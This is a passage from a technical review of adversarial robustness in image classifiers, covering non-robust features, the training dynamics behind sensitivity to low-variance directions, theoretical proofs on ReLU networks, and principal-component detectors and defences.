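None of these experiments shows which properties of an image non-robust features respond to. Springer and colleagues suspected that many respond to parts of objects rather than to accidental regularities in the dataset, and so are entangled with robust features.

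To test this, they trained networks on random-label and fixed-label sets and evaluated them on robustified images, where only the features of a robust network should predict the class. A network that had learned only accidental regularities should therefore do no better than chance, and one trained on the fixed-label set should do worse than chance.

Springer and colleagues used several versions of the test images, made with networks of different robustness. On CIFAR-10 images robustified with a network adversarially trained at a budget of 0.5, the random-label network reached 23.4% accuracy and the fixed-label network reached 14.3%, where chance is 10%. On a low-resolution version of the nine ImageNet groups, the two networks reached 28.6% and 24.4%, and the researchers put chance at about 11%. The fixed-label result on CIFAR-10 is weak, only four points above chance, but the ImageNet result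 is clearer.

Useful non-robust features can still exist if they are entangled with robust ones, but they are then likely to be fragile measurements of things like a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The 2019 account also allowed for patterns unrelated to anything a person would recognise. Springer and colleagues reasoned that if robust patterns contain the small patterns that other networks rely on, changing the robust patterns should disturb the small ones. They therefore expected attacks designed against robust networks to transfer better than attacks designed against standard ones. Their experiments confirmed this, including for attacks aimed at a particular target class.

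### Do the features help other kinds of learning?

A network can learn to associate almost any mark with a class if the mark appears often enough in that class's training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues therefore argue that usefulness for classification is too weak a test of whether a feature is real, and that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

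In 2023, Li and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, contrastive learning trains it to produce similar activations for altered versions of the same picture, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations and measured its accuracy. They divided this by the accuracy that the same method reached with original images, so a score of 1 means that the constructed images were as useful as the originals.

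| CIFAR-10 training images | Supervised | Diffusion | Contrastive | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to a robust network | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Matched to a standard network | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the images matched to a standard network scored 0.65 with supervised training and at most 0.14 with the other methods. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for networks trained in one way rarely fooled networks trained in another. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for one way of learning.

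The way the images were built may explain part of this result. An image matched to a standard network still looks like the random picture it started from, and its label is unrelated to what that picture shows. A method that learns without labels will probably represent the visible picture, which accounts for nearly all of the variation in pixel values, so its activations will contain little information about the label. In images matched to a robust network, the visible content and the label agree. The low scores are therefore good evidence that non-robust features are faint and that networks rarely learn them unless they help predict the training labels. The 2019 definition requires only that these features predict the class in ordinary photographs, and the low scores aren't evidence against that.

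Li and colleagues also question the robustified set, reporting that networks trained on it are not robust under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. They doubt that anyone has extracted truly robust features from real images. The results in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* partly support them. With an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, a network trained on robustified images had a robust accuracy of 42%, compared with 4% for a standard network and 83% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, the network trained on robustified images had 2% and the adversarially trained one had 62%.

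Only 6% of successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on robustified images failed to affect other copies of it, as judged by a score below 0.05 on the measure described above. If the network were vulnerable only to bugs, most of the attacks should have failed to affect the other copies. The result suggests that the network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none. The researchers then rebuilt the images again to match the activations of this network. The new images mostly resembled their random starting pictures, as they do when the procedure uses a standard network.

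They explain this by entanglement. A robust feature contains smaller patterns that also predict the class, and a network with standard training can use those patterns instead of the whole feature. The 2019 procedure therefore reduced the non-robust signal without removing it. This also complicates the experiment by Springer and colleagues. Their robustified test images may have contained non-robust signals too, in which case a network could score above chance by using those signals directly. However, the presence of such signals in robustified images would itself be a sign of entanglement.

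### Medical images

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of animals and vehicles, but *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applies the random-label design to five medical datasets, including tissue slides, X-rays, ultrasound images and CT scans. The researchers shrank all images to 32 by 32 pixels and used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally regardless of size.

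Networks trained only on the perturbed and relabelled images beat chance on all five datasets. They reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% on pneumonia X-rays (chance is 50%). The experiments did not include a fixed-label version, so leaked robust features could explain part of these results.

The study also compared standard and adversarially trained networks on the original medical images. On tissue slides, the standard network reached 89% accuracy and the robust one 76%. When the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions, the order reversed: the standard network averaged 25% and the robust one 46%. The pattern was the same for retinal scans, but not for pneumonia X-rays. On the retinal scans, the standard network fell from 83% to 28% and the robust one from 73% to 61%.

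These corruptions are not adversarial, so non-robust features may also be unreliable when images come from a worse scanner. The study did not test that directly, because it used artificial corruptions and no images from other hospitals. It also did not train any network on corrupted images, and doing so might have narrowed the difference.

### Do non-robust features mislead networks on unaltered images?

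A useful feature agrees with the label only on average, so it must point to the wrong class in some ordinary pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such pictures among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1, testing both on the unperturbed images.

Both networks were right on 66% of the images and both were wrong on 20%. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 images (10%), and only the robust network was right on 2,140 (4%). The difference of 2,862 images accounts for the standard network's entire lead of almost six points. Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 images jammed because they believe that non-robust features in them outweigh visible evidence for the right class. If the two groups do reflect the effect of non-robust features, these features help more than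 twice as often as they harm.

To test whether fine detail was responsible, they removed high spatial frequencies from the images and ran the standard network again. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 32% on the jammed images and fell from 100% to 85% on images that both networks had originally classified correctly. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 24% on images that only the standard network had originally classified correctly.

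Some of these changes come from how the images were selected. The standard network was wrong on every jammed image by definition, so any alteration that changes its answers can only raise its accuracy there. Two standard networks trained from different starting values would also disagree on some images, and comparing them would show how much of the effect is ordinary disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the fine detail of jammed images with the broad structure of images that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network assigned the jammed image's wrong class to only 0.17% of the combined images. They infer that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the shapes in the image it came from. But they used broad structure that the networks could already recognise, so the fine detail may have been too weak to change the classification.

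Which images are jammed depends heavily on the network and the exact framing. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges and resized the images, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images left the group and 873 others joined it. Groups defined with different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined images. The group's size was more stable, between 3% and 5% of the validation images for all 17 robust networks they tried. Non-robust features therefore seem to mislead standard networks at a fairly steady rate, but a crop that a person would hardly notice can change which photographs they affect.

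## Why does ordinary training give weight to low-magnitude directions?

In the fixed-label experiment, a network had to learn from faint signals because the visible content pointed to the wrong class. Correctly labelled photographs also contain strong signals, and a network could in principle rely on those alone, but standard networks still learn the faint ones. Part of the reason is statistical, and we can work out that part exactly for a linear classifier with two classes.

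### The best weights for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the labels y = +1 and y = −1 are equally common, and the images of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The vector μ contains the class signal of each coordinate. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances within a class, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. The classifier with the fewest errors picks the class under which the image x is more probable. A Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−½(x − yμ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − yμ)). When we take the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, the terms quadratic in x cancel and leave

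log p(x | +1) − log p(x | −1) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The best classifier therefore returns the sign of w·x, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹μ.

Standard training leads toward the same classifier. A common loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). With unlimited data, its average is lowest when the score w·x equals the log-ratio above, which means w = 2Σ⁻¹μ. The factor of 2 doesn't change any predictions.

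If the coordinates vary independently within each class, the weight of coordinate i is

wᵢ = μᵢ / sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the standard deviation within a class. (The σ of the earlier sections also includes the difference between the classes, so σ² = s² + μ².)

Shrinking one coordinate to a tenth of its size shrinks its signal and spread by the same factor, so its best weight grows tenfold. The product wᵢxᵢ stays the same, and so do the scores, the loss and the accuracy. In this sense, standard loss does not depend on magnitude. But the adversary can still perturb this coordinate by ε, and doing so now shifts the score ten times as far.

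In this formula, a coordinate with a small spread still gets zero weight if it has no class signal. If its signal shrinks while its spread stays the same, its weight shrinks too.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two independent coordinates, A and B. A has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. B has class means of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class. The overall σ is about 1.4 along A and 0.05 along B, so B is a low-magnitude direction for the ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.141.

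For any linear classifier, the quantity y w·x is positive when the prediction is right. It has mean w·μ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), and the worst perturbation of length ε lowers it by ε‖w‖. So

robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. At ε = 0, A alone reaches Φ(1), or 84.1%, and B alone reaches Φ(2.5), or 99.4%.

The best weights are 1/1² = 1 for A and 0.05/0.02² = 125 for B. The mean of y w·x is then 1 + 6.25 = 7.25 and its standard deviation is √7.25, or about 2.69, so the accuracy is 99.6%. A perturbation of 0.141 lowers the mean by about 17.6, to −10.4, and robust accuracy drops below 0.01%. A classifier that uses only A has a robust accuracy of 80.5%.

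The average image is only 7.25/125, or 0.058, from the boundary of the best classifier, although the class means are 2 apart along A.

Few real components predict the class nearly as well as B, but even weakly predictive ones can get large weights. Along the last 1,024 principal components of CIFAR-10, the typical standard deviation is about 0.006. Suppose one of these components has a class signal of 0.00006. Used alone, it would give an accuracy of only 50.4%, but its best weight would be about 1.7, which is more than A's. Together, 1,024 independent components like this would reach about 63%. These figures assume Gaussian data and a linear classifier, which real images and networks don't match, so they only illustrate how faint signals can accumulate and why using them requires a steep classifier.

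### Weight on directions that predict nothing

A classifier can also put weight on a low-variance direction that doesn't help it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, compared linear classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean. The nearest-centroid classifier uses the weights μ, without the factor Σ⁻¹. They measured a classifier's vulnerability by the angle between its weights and μ. This angle is about 87 degrees for the best classifier in the worked example. They showed that tilting the boundary along a low-variance component can make a classifier arbitrarily vulnerable without affecting its accuracy.

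Such a tilt can barely reduce accuracy. Suppose a classifier uses A with weight 1 and adds a third coordinate that has no class signal and a standard deviation of 0.001. With a weight of 100, this coordinate adds noise of only 0.1 to the score, and accuracy falls from 84.1% to 84.0%. But a change of 0.141 along it moves the score by 14, enough to reverse almost every prediction. Although the best weight is zero, a weight of 100 barely increases the loss, so a limited training sample may not determine the weight precisely.

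Regularisation, which penalises large weights, limits this effect. Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier was close to the nearest-centroid classifier under strong regularisation, but when regularisation was weak it tilted to overfit the training images, and small perturbations could fool it. Reducing regularisation from a high level also lowered the error rate, however, so a moderate tilt probably captured some real signal.

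Tanay and Griffin also constructed images on which tilting the boundary would not help a linear classifier. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the noisy half and weighted the other half evenly. They could change its output only by turning the black or white half grey, which a person would notice.

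Neural networks seem to have the same freedom. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) found that natural image datasets contain frequencies whose removal barely affects accuracy. Networks trained with different optimisation methods differed widely in their robustness to perturbations along those frequencies. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which does not fully constrain how networks use irrelevant information. Ordinary training may therefore make a network sensitive to low-magnitude directions either because they help predict the class or because little in the loss prevents it. The fixed-label results are evidence that at least some of this sensitivity helps predict the class.

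### Gradient descent starts with the strong directions

The formula Σ⁻¹μ describes where training ends if it runs to completion. In practice, networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss:

w ← w − α∇L(w).

Here L is the average loss, ∇L its gradient and α the step size. In the worked example, gradient descent on the logistic loss from zero weights first moves in proportion to μ, so A's weight grows twenty times as fast as B's. The classifier starts out close to the nearest-centroid one. With enough data and enough steps, the weight on B must eventually reach 125 times the weight on A. Classifiers along the way have these accuracies:

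| Weight on B relative to A | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.141 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.2% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.3% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 92.9% | 53.2% |
| 30 | 98.4% | 6.8% |
| 125 | 99.6% | under 0.01% |

B's weight starts far from its target and approaches it slowly. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in each direction. For the logistic loss, it is the average of xxᵀ multiplied by a factor that depends on the score, so the loss curves strongly in directions where the images have large values. At zero weights, the curvature along A is about 690 times that along B. Gradient descent uses one step size for every direction, so the step must be small enough not to overshoot along A, which makes it much smaller than B alone would require.

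### Can incomplete training cause vulnerability?

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) argues that this slow learning is itself a source of adversarial examples. It gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak distinguishes the remaining birds from insects. A classifier that has learned wing length well and beaks poorly may label every training example correctly, yet a small change to some of those examples can push them across its decision boundary.

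In their data model, the classes overlap on the high-variance coordinates. On each of these, one class is spread evenly from −k to l − k and the other from −(l − k) to k, where l is the width of each range and k sets the overlap. On the low-variance coordinates, each class fills a small cube around its own mean, and the two cubes do not touch. So a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by using the low-variance coordinates.

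They analysed logistic regression and a two-layer linear network on this data. In their theorem, the number of steps needed to get close to the best weights does not depend on the ratio of the variances for the high-variance coordinates. For the low-variance ones, it grows with

(s_high / s_low)²,

the squared ratio of the standard deviations within a class. The loss falls quickly to a level that depends on how much the classes overlap in the high-variance coordinates, then slowly. Haldar and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence, since the loss can already be small while the weights on the low-variance coordinates are still far from their best values. If the high-variance coordinates separate the classes on their own, the slow phase does not occur.

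The ratio may exaggerate the delay for features like the beak. The Hessian depends on the average square of a coordinate, which includes the distance between the class means as well as the spread around them. A beak that is present in one class and absent in the other has no spread within either class, but it still contributes curvature if the two values are far apart.

In the worked example, further training reduces robust accuracy from 80.5% to almost zero. Haldar and colleagues expect complete training to produce robustness instead. Their reason is that, when the classes can be separated, continued training with the logistic loss moves a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin one, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

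The results differ because a feature can vary little within each class and still differ greatly between classes. In the bird example, the gap between having and not having a beak is too wide for a small perturbation to bridge. Such a direction counts as high-magnitude here, even if each class varies little along it. Coordinate B has a class signal of 0.05, well below the budget of 0.141, so no amount of training can make that signal robust. The argument about incomplete training therefore applies to low-variance features whose class signal exceeds the budget.

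Haldar and colleagues make a related assumption when they explain why adversarial training works. If the perturbation budget is smaller than the gap between the classes, perturbing the training images spreads them out along the low-variance directions, which increases the curvature there and speeds up learning.

### Longer training and second-order methods

To test their explanation on images, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on unaltered MNIST digits and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The training lasted 1,000 passes through the data, although the training loss was close to zero after about ten. Test accuracy stayed nearly constant, at about 100% on MNIST and 95% on FashionMNIST, while robust accuracy increased throughout.

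They compared Adam, a common first-order method that uses gradients without measuring curvature, with a combination of Adam and KFAC, which approximates the inverse curvature with little compute. Such second-order methods are modelled on Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian and so takes larger steps where the loss is flatter. If slow learning of flat directions causes vulnerability, KFAC should help, and robustness did improve much faster with it. Under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, robust accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. For comparison, they cite 3.5% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network in earlier work.

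On CIFAR-10, they trained with Adam alone for 4,000 passes because they lacked the hardware for KFAC. They report about 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 and cite earlier figures of 0% for standard training and 47% for adversarial training.

The 60% needs independent confirmation because it would mean that an ordinarily trained network outperforms an adversarially trained one. The main results depend on one gradient-based attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). After thousands of passes, a network's scores may be so large that the loss on a correctly classified image rounds to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow, even if an adversarial example is nearby. The leaderboard's sequence of four attacks, or a certificate, would give a more reliable estimate.

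Even if the numbers hold up, they don't show which directions the networks learned late, because Haldar and colleagues did not measure how sensitivity to low-variance components changed during training. They also found no improvement from longer training in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance over a batch of images. They attribute this to a different implicit bias, or preference among the many solutions that fit the training data. Many standard image classifiers use batch normalisation, so incomplete convergence would not fully explain their vulnerability.

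Training can also converge slowly to a robust boundary when the data has no low-variance direction. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two rectified linear unit (ReLU) neurons. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The training set has only two points, −1 and +1 on a line, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point.

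Once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0. For almost all starting values, the remaining distance after t steps is proportional to 1/ln(t), so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Progress is this slow because the boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only logarithmically. The result covers only a tiny network, and Smorodinsky and colleagues conjecture that larger ones are no faster. But it shows that robustness gained late in training does not necessarily mean the network was learning low-variance directions.

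### Non-robust networks even after complete training

Other proofs describe two-layer ReLU networks (whose output is a weighted sum of ReLU neurons) that remain vulnerable no matter how long they are trained, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gave the first proof, which concerns robustness on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples from clustered data. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) then followed gradient descent step by step to work out what the individual neurons learn. All three proofs assume that both classes make up a substantial share of the data. In the table, d is the number of input dimensions.

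| Proof | Data | Training | Perturbation that fools the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | m nearly orthogonal points of length √d, with m at most about d/3 | Gradient flow on both layers | About √(d/m), on training points |
| Frei and colleagues | k clusters with nearly orthogonal means of length √d and equal spread in every direction | Gradient flow on both layers | About √(d/k), on new points |
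| Li, Pan and colleagues | k clusters with exactly orthogonal means of length √d and equal spread in every direction | Gradient descent from small weights, with the second layer fixed | About √(d/k), on new points |

In each setting, there is a network that withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d. It uses a separate neuron for each training point or cluster, and each neuron's bias keeps it at zero on the others. Near any point, only one neuron is active, and the output changes slowly.

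Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does not find this network. The first two proofs rely on an earlier theorem by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow with the logistic loss converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

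where θ contains all the network's parameters and f(xᵢ) is its output for example i. For a linear classifier, small weights mean a wide margin, so solving this problem gives the most robust boundary. For a network with several neurons, the two goals can conflict.

As a rough calculation, consider k orthogonal points of the same class, each of length √d, and ignore the biases. A neuron that gives one point a score of 1 needs weights of effective length 1/√d, so k separate neurons need a total of k/√d. A single neuron that points towards the sum of all k points gives each a score of 1 with a length of only √(k/d). Sharing a neuron therefore reduces the total length by a factor of √k. But the shared neuron's output is √k times as steep as that of each separate neuron, so a perturbation smaller by the same factor can reverse it.

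Frei and colleagues showed that trained networks remain sensitive to all the cluster directions at once. A single perturbation, proportional to the sum of the cluster means with each multiplied by its label, changes the network's prediction on almost every example, with its sign flipped where needed. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that each neuron converges to roughly the average of the cluster means of its class, which they called feature averaging. Their proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, but networks in their experiments behaved the same way on synthetic data with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

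In these proofs, the adversary exploits one of the highest-variance directions in that synthetic data. The standard deviation along it is about √(3072/10), or 17.5, compared with 1 in directions unrelated to the cluster means. Low magnitude is therefore not the cause of the weakness, and deleting the low-variance directions would not remove it.

It is less clear how much of the vulnerability of real image classifiers these results explain. With ten clusters, √d is only about three times √(d/k), and the proofs do not determine constant factors. The assumptions of Frei and colleagues limit the number of clusters to about a tenth of d. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that is about 300 clusters, at which √d is about 17 times √(d/k). The condition used by Vardi and colleagues allows at most 1,024 training images of that size, even if all are exactly orthogonal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training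 images, and they are far from orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues extended the proof to larger datasets in which few examples lie exactly on the margin, and their experiments suggest that the same perturbation also works beyond these limits.

More detailed labels may make a network more robust by reducing feature averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that if each example's label names its cluster, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster and the network reaches robustness of order √d. Non-robust networks can also fit these labels almost perfectly, so the labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging the first five classes into one group and the last five into another. A network trained on the original ten labels was more robust at telling the groups apart than one trained on the two group labels. But ten classes are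 far from enough to prevent adversarial examples. The standard CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues attacked had also learned from all ten labels, and their robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 0%.

### Faint features that occur all over the image

A proof by Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, concerns low-magnitude features and suggests how a network can learn them quickly despite the low curvature along their directions.

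They divide an image into patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, with strength α. All the others contain a faint feature, such as a fur texture, with strength β, which is about as large as the random noise in the patch. The ℓ∞ budget is also of this order, so an adversary can replace the faint feature of one class with that of another but can barely weaken the strong one. The key assumption is that the faint patches are numerous enough to outweigh the strong ones when we add up powers of their strengths:

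Σ α^τ (strong patches) ≪ Σ β^τ (faint patches), for some τ ≥ 3.

The network is a two-layer convolutional one that applies the same filters to every patch. Its activation function is a smoothed ReLU, proportional to the cube of its input near zero. If A is a filter's weight on the strong feature and B its weight on the faint one, then early in training each step increases them by amounts proportional to

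A² Σ α³ and B² Σ β³.

Because all patches contribute to the same filter, many faint patches together can change it more than one strong patch can. The squares make the weight that is ahead grow faster, so its lead widens. By the time B is large enough to classify the training images, the loss is almost flat and A hardly grows any more.

In Li and Li's simulation, each image had one strong patch with α = 2 and fifteen faint ones with β = 1, so the sums of cubes are 8 and 15. Standard training mostly learned the faint feature. Li and Li proved that in the general model, standard training reaches nearly perfect accuracy on new images but nearly zero robust accuracy. A robust network that uses only the strong features would also achieve almost zero standard loss, but gradient descent reaches the non-robust solution first.

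The network favors the faint feature because the feature is repeated across the image and the network's filters cover every patch. By contrast, Σ⁻¹μ gives a faint coordinate a large weight when its signal is large relative to its spread. The network also need not learn as slowly as Haldar and colleagues' linear models, which have a separate weight for each coordinate and so cannot pool evidence from many places.

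Whether the feature counts as faint depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can alter all fifteen patches at once. With a single ℓ2 budget for the whole image, erasing the feature from all fifteen patches takes a perturbation of size √15, or about 3.9, while erasing the strong feature takes 2. The faint feature would therefore be the harder one to erase in this simulation, although Li and Li say their results extend to other norms. The low-variance principal components of CIFAR-10 are faint in the ℓ2 sense, so the proof does not directly cover them.

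Li and Li also followed training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. To track non-robust and robust features, they rebuilt images to match the activations of a standard and an adversarially trained network respectively, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. During standard training, networks became much better at classifying the images matched to a standard network. That agrees with the theory, but it was likely anyway, because a network in standard training probably responds to the same things as another standard network. We also can't tell from the images whether the features were faint and widespread, as the proof assumes, or vulnerable for some other reason.

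## Do attacks run along low-magnitude directions?

If networks are vulnerable because they rely on low-magnitude directions, adversarial perturbations should lie mostly along those directions, and a classifier without access to them should be harder to fool. Both predictions hold in the worked example from the last section. The smallest perturbation that fools a linear classifier is parallel to its weights, so with weights of 1 on A and 125 on B, it lies almost entirely along B. Deleting B increases the average image's distance from the boundary about 17-fold, from 0.058 to 1, but lowers accuracy from 99.6% to 84.1%. Real images fit this pattern only partly.

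### Where the perturbations lie

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) compared ordinary and adversarial images after whitening each one, which means dividing its coordinate along each principal component by the standard deviation along that component. In adversarial images, the whitened values for the lowest-ranked components had unusually high variance. The paper's detector used only this variance, computed for CIFAR-10 from the 2,500th component onwards. A random adversarial image had higher variance than a random unaltered one 100% of the time when the attack took a single large step, and 92.8% of the time when it took many small ones.

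Whitening magnifies the last components so much that almost any perturbation would stand out. The single-step attack changed every CIFAR-10 value by 10/255, or 0.039. Changes of that size with random signs would typically move an image by about 0.039 along every component. Along the last 1,024, the typical standard deviation is about 0.006, so the detector would probably flag random noise of the same size too. The result therefore shows that adversarial perturbations don't follow the usual pattern of variation in photographs, but not that they are larger along the last components than along the others.

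Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to build attacks that kept the variance of these components within its normal range. They produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, but they warned that future attacks might bypass the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner confirmed this in 2017, when they defeated ten detection methods. An attacker who knows about such a detector can evade it, so unusual activity in the lowest components is a common side effect of attacks, but attacks can succeed without it.

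In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) also separated adversarial from ordinary images, using ImageNet. They computed components for each image separately, treating its rows of pixels as the data points. They then rebuilt the image from fewer and fewer components, and recorded how many were left when the network's answer first changed and how confident the network was at that point. A simple classifier trained on these two numbers detected adversarial images with 93% accuracy, even when the attack and the network were different from those it was trained on.

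This is weak evidence about low-magnitude directions, because the components describe how the rows of one picture differ from each other, not how pictures differ across a dataset. Two of the three attacks also search for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output, so their images are just across the decision boundary, and removing almost any detail could move them back. Jere and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

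The thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* directly measured how perturbations are distributed among the principal components of a whole dataset. It used three networks on each of four tasks, including CIFAR-10 and house-number photographs. For 10,000 images per task, it estimated the nearest point on the decision boundary and split the perturbation to that point into parts along each principal component.

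| Group of components | Share of the images' variance | Share of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | under about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | most of the remainder |
| Lowest | 1% | 40–80% |

Each middle component contributed more than each of the lowest ones. The lowest components added up to a large share only because there are so many of them. On CIFAR-10, the lowest group contains roughly 80% of all components, so a perturbation in a random direction would also have about 80% of its size there, and about 0.5% in the top group. Attacks on these networks are more concentrated in the middle components than random noise is.

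The thesis's calculation of these shares also overstates the importance of the lowest group for an ℓ2 adversary. It adds up the absolute sizes of the movements along the components, while an ℓ2 budget limits the sum of their squares. If a perturbation moves an image by 0.1 units along each of 2,500 low components and by 0.3 along each of 500 middle ones, the low components make up 62% of the summed sizes but only 36% of the squared length.

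A concentration of attacks along the middle components fits the earlier estimate that useful features there can have class signals small enough for a perturbation of 0.14 to reverse.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, identified directions from the network's decision boundaries rather than from the variance of the data. For each class, they moved images of other classes just across the boundary into that class and measured how sharply the boundary curved in different directions. It curved strongly in a limited number of directions and was nearly flat in most. Moving an image along a strongly curved direction raised or lowered the score of one class, almost regardless of what the image showed. One such direction for the class "frog" looked like faint diamond-shaped stripes, and adding them to a picture of a deer caused the network to classify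 it as a frog.

They then projected the test images onto some of these directions, much as Prach and Lampert later did with principal components. The network often reached most of its accuracy with a fairly small number of strongly curved directions, while the flattest ones contributed little. Perturbations from three attacks were also concentrated in the strongly curved directions. Jetley and colleagues conclude that a network is vulnerable along the same directions it uses to classify.

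They also confined an attack to chosen subspaces. The attack needed the smallest perturbations in subspaces that preserved enough of the image for a person to recognise the object, and much larger ones in subspaces that did not. This pattern is partly to be expected, since a larger subspace both retains more of the image and gives the attacker more options. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks work mainly in directions where images have almost no visible content.

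### Deleting the low-variance components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues tested the second prediction in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017). They first trained a linear support vector machine on MNIST and examined its weight on each principal component. The weights tended to grow as the components' variance fell, and many components with very low variance had large weights. The first component was an exception. It had the largest weight because it lies close to the line between the class means and so predicts the class unusually well.

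The trend agrees with the formula wᵢ = μᵢ/sᵢ² from the last section. When two components are equally predictive, the formula gives more weight to the one with lower variance, so the best attack on the classifier relies heavily on low-variance components.

Bhagoji and colleagues then projected all images onto the top components, trained new classifiers on the result and attacked them. In the table below, the attacker knows about the projection and designs the perturbation to account for it. MNIST images have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the neural network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Perturbation sizes are ℓ2 lengths except in the last row.

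| Classifier and attack | Components kept | Accuracy before and after | Perturbation needed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, best possible attack | 80 | 91.5% → 90.6% | 0.16 → 0.95, to fool it on 50% of images |
| Linear SVM, best possible attack | 40 | 91.5% → 89.0% | 0.5 → 2.5, to fool it on 98% |
| Neural network, single-step attack | 40 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 1.3 → 2.0, to fool it on 60% |
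| Neural network, many-step attack | 40 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 1.5 → 2.2, to fool it on 90% |
| Neural network, single-step ℓ∞ attack | 40 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 0.11 → 0.23, to fool it on 90% |

Bhagoji and colleagues summarise the gain as an increase of up to five times in the perturbation needed, with accuracy falling by about 0.5–2% in most cases. The large gains are for the linear classifier. For the neural network, the strongest attack needed a perturbation only 1.4 times as large, and at a length of 1.5 it still succeeded on 64% of the images. On their other dataset, of smartphone sensor readings, the gain for a linear classifier was about 1.5 times.

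Making the low-variance components expensive worked about as well as deleting them. Bhagoji and colleagues multiplied an image's position along each component by a power of its standard deviation, which shrinks the faint components relative to the strong ones. For a linear SVM, this is equivalent to changing the usual penalty on large weights from Σwᵢ² to

Σ wᵢ² / σᵢ²ᶜ,

where c sets the strength of the effect. At c = 2, using a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation costs 10,000 times as much for the same weight. With this setting, the neural network lost only 0.15 points of accuracy. A single-step perturbation of length 1.5 fooled it on 34% of images, compared with 72% without any defence and 39% when it had access only to the top 40 components.

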